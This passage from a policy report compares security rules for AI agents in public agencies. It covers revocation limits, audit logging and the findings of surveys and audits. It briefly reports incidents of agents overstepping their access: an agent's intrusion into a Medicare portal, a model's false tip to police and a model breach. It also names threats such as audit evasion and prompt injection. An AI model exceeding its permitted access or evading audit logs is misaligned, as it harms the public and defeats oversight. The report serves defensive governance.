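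A reporting duty can only shorten the delay after a developer discovers what its agent has done. OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. If the law had required a report within three days of that date, Services Australia would have known by 15 August instead of 11 September. This would have been nearly four weeks sooner, but still about eight weeks after the intrusion.

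Other developers have also been slow to notice or confirm incidents involving their models. Parnes writes that an Anthropic model's false tip to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model. An Australian agency would still need its own monitoring, then, rather than relying on developers to detect incidents.

The European Union's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or withdraw those benefits. This covers systems like the benefits agent. From December 2027, such systems will have to log events, let a person interrupt them and resist attempts to exploit their weaknesses. But the Act sets no deadline for connected agencies to start refusing a stopped agent. A stop button at the benefits agency could satisfy the duty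 to allow interruption even if the tax agency kept accepting a stolen copy of the agent's token.

### The texts side by side

The table shows the status of each text in December 2026.

| Text | Status | Who it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Allied guidance | Voluntary | Organisations that build, sell or run agents |
| NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Voluntary | Developers and standards bodies |
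| NIST's identity principles | Voluntary, with a practice guide to follow | Organisations that use agents |
| October 2026 incident practices | Voluntary, as National Law Review notes | Mainly organisations that train or test agents |
| NIST's overlays for agents | Planned, with no draft listed | Users of NIST's control catalogue |
| NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53 | Binding | US federal agencies |
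| OMB's M-26-14 | Binding | US federal agencies, except for national security systems |
| FedRAMP's Consolidated Rules | Binding | US federal agencies that use cloud services |
| Britain's code of practice | Voluntary | Developers and operators of AI |
| Australia's reporting duty | Promised, not yet law | AI developers |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 | Suppliers and users of high-risk systems |

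Four of these texts cover security controls in enough detail to compare with the five threats. In the next table, "testable" means an assessor could run a check and find that an agency had failed. "General" means the text sets a goal but lets the agency decide what counts as meeting it.

| Threat | Allied guidance (voluntary) | SP 800-53 (binding) | M-26-14 (binding) | NIST's identity principles (voluntary) |
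|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity spoofing | Testable: refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry | General: identify users and the programs that act for them | Testable, for logs only: record the identity used | General: give each agent its own identity |
| Privilege escalation | Testable: agents cannot change their own privileges. General: grant the fewest rights needed | General: grant the fewest rights needed | Testable, for logs only: record changes in privilege | General: keep access minimal and temporary |
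| Resource abuse | General: limit resource use and interrupt long tasks | General: limit the denial-of-service attacks that the agency lists | Silent | None that Biometric Update reports |
| Delayed revocation | General: withdraw extra rights as soon as a subtask ends | General: revoke tokens under the agency's own policy | Silent | General: keep access revocable |
| Audit evasion | Testable: agents cannot write to logs, and a person approves requests to delete them | General: protect logs from unauthorised changes | Testable: keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year | Testable: the agent cannot alter its own record |

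The most specific rules about agents are voluntary, and the binding rules leave most of the detail to each agency. None of the four sets a time limit for cutting off an agent or a cap on what one task may spend. An agency that wants every system to refuse its benefits agent within five minutes has to set that limit itself, and nobody outside the agency will penalise it if it sets a limit of five hours instead.

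### What surveys and auditors have found

The most detailed figures on agencies come from a May 2026 survey of 275 IT and security leaders in US federal civilian and defence organisations. The research company Market Connections ran it, and Netskope, Kovalsky's employer, paid for it. Kovalsky reports three results:

- 11% said AI was fully integrated into their zero trust architecture, a design in which systems keep checking requests even from inside the network.
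- 24% reported high or complete visibility into the requests that AI software exchanges with other programs.
- 78% agreed that organisations should manage AI agents and tools within that architecture, not treat them as exceptions.

Kovalsky does not give the wording of the questions or explain how Market Connections chose the respondents. If it had picked them at random, the 24% figure would have a margin of error of about five percentage points. He also writes that 11% "of agencies" reported full integration, but Market Connections surveyed individuals, several of whom may work at the same agency. Both figures cover AI in general, not just agents.

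Netskope sells security products for this kind of traffic, so it has a reason to publicise low visibility. But respondents may also have overestimated their visibility, since they can't count requests they never see. The survey is reasonable evidence that many federal security managers think they can't see AI traffic clearly. It doesn't establish how many agencies could list their agents' permissions, although Kovalsky asserts that few could.

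A second figure comes from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which vets people for US security clearances. In a FedScoop opinion piece, *Why federal agencies need to rethink trusted access in the age of AI*, Gary Barlet of the security vendor Illumio cites a DCSA bulletin in which 44% of surveyed organisations had minimal to no visibility into AI agents' activity. He doesn't give the sample, the question or the share of respondents that were government bodies. Unlike Netskope's figure, this one is specifically about agents, but it can't be used as a compliance rate for federal agencies.

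Official reviews of ordinary security are stronger evidence because inspectors examined systems instead of asking managers to rate themselves. Most of the IRS systems they sampled had missed the 30-day patching deadline. The sample was small and the finding doesn't concern agents, but it suggests that a binding rule with a specific deadline doesn't guarantee compliance. An agency that takes more than 30 days to fix a critical flaw won't meet a five-minute limit for revoking an agent unless it automates and tests the revocation process.

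An auditor could learn more from a short exercise than from another survey. She could compare the benefits agency's list of agents with the active accounts in the payment system, then time how long the agency takes to revoke one of those accounts.

### Whether the low-risk limit is workable

Agencies are under pressure to use agents for more than low-risk work. In June 2026 a presidential memo pushed US national security agencies to move faster on AI (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). In September the president ordered the creation of America.gov, a single conversational platform for federal services that have more than 100,000 users a year. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, people will be able to sign in, ask questions and, where the law and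 the technology allow, complete transactions. If a language model carries out those transactions through tools, it will be an agent that handles sensitive data.

The six allied agencies argue for caution because current evaluation methods can miss critical problems, which makes it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. If they are right, an official who approves an agent to handle tax records cannot know how likely it is to leak them. Benchmark results for prompt injection support their argument, since they vary widely even for the same model.

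But most public services involve somebody's income, health or address. A strict ban on sensitive tasks would limit agents to little more than giving opening times and finding forms, which ordinary websites already do. The guidance also recommends that several agents and a person approve high-stakes actions, which implies that agents may take part in them. A ban could also encourage staff to use unapproved tools. DCSA warned that such tools can expose data in new ways, although Barlet's article doesn't cite evidence that bans increase their use.

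The limit is more workable if the agency applies it to each permission instead of to the whole agent. The benefits agent could send appointment reminders on its own from the first day. It could read payslips and draft changes for a caseworker only after a senior official had approved an exception, and it might never be allowed to change bank accounts. This fits the guidance's advice to increase an agent's autonomy in steps and reduce it after failures.

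The guidance provides no threshold for taking the next step, so the agency has to choose one before the trial begins. Otherwise, managers under pressure to clear a backlog can decide afterwards that whatever the agent achieved was good enough. The agency might require 300 randomly chosen drafts without a serious error and a successful revocation test. It should also publish the exceptions it grants, so that auditors can see whether it has come to treat everything as "low-risk".

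### Whether agents need rules of their own

In an August 2026 post, NIST wrote that many of the identity problems with agents have existed in identity systems for decades, and that existing standards are the best foundation to build on. The six allied agencies similarly want organisations to manage AI security within their established frameworks. SP 800-53 already limits access for both users and the programs that act for them, so the rule applies to the benefits agent even though it contains a language model.

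Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that Ryan Galluzzo of NIST described two groups among those who commented on the agency's concept paper: one that wants to develop today's standards and a smaller one that wants something radically new. The commenters are not a representative sample, and many may sell products built on current standards.

The Kantara Initiative, an industry group for digital identity, reached the opposite view. It tried to extend its existing risk framework to agents and decided they needed a separate one, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*. It reasoned that people can create agents without any standard process for issuing credentials, copy them in large numbers, and run them for seconds or indefinitely. Kantara also describes "identity drift", in which an agent's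 abilities change while the level of trust placed in it stays the same.

Some of Kantara's examples support its conclusion only weakly. Orphaned identities and dormant credentials are old problems with ordinary software accounts, and an agency can deal with both through expiry dates and named owners. Identity drift is harder for existing rules to handle, because a new version of a model may do things the agency never tested even though it keeps the same key, role and permissions.

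Kovalsky identifies another gap in zero trust systems, which recheck a user when signs such as an unusual location or device appear. An agent signs in once and then works from the same computer all day, so a hijacked agent may never trigger another check. The six agencies also acknowledge that governance designed for people does not always suit agents. Parnes adds that the monitoring in the October incident practices omits the identity layer, including the tokens and access grants that a deployed agent uses to act. Those grants could also give an affected agency evidence not written by the agent itself.

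The major incidents so far mostly support the case for existing rules. The Drift thief used stolen tokens, PocketOS kept a token with too many permissions, and the Medicare portal had an unfixed flaw. Narrower token permissions and faster repairs would have prevented or limited all of these incidents. Prompt injection is different because the request comes from the expected agent with valid permissions, and the usual log fields don't record what led the agent to make it.

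Agencies therefore need additions to their existing rulebook rather than a separate one for agents. The additions would cover delegation chains, the source of each instruction, a review after every change of model, a budget for each task and a time limit for revocation. Overlays suit this well because inspectors already check agencies against the underlying catalogue. Until NIST issues overlays for agents, an agency can put its own figures in each system's security plan, which would give inspectors something definite to test.
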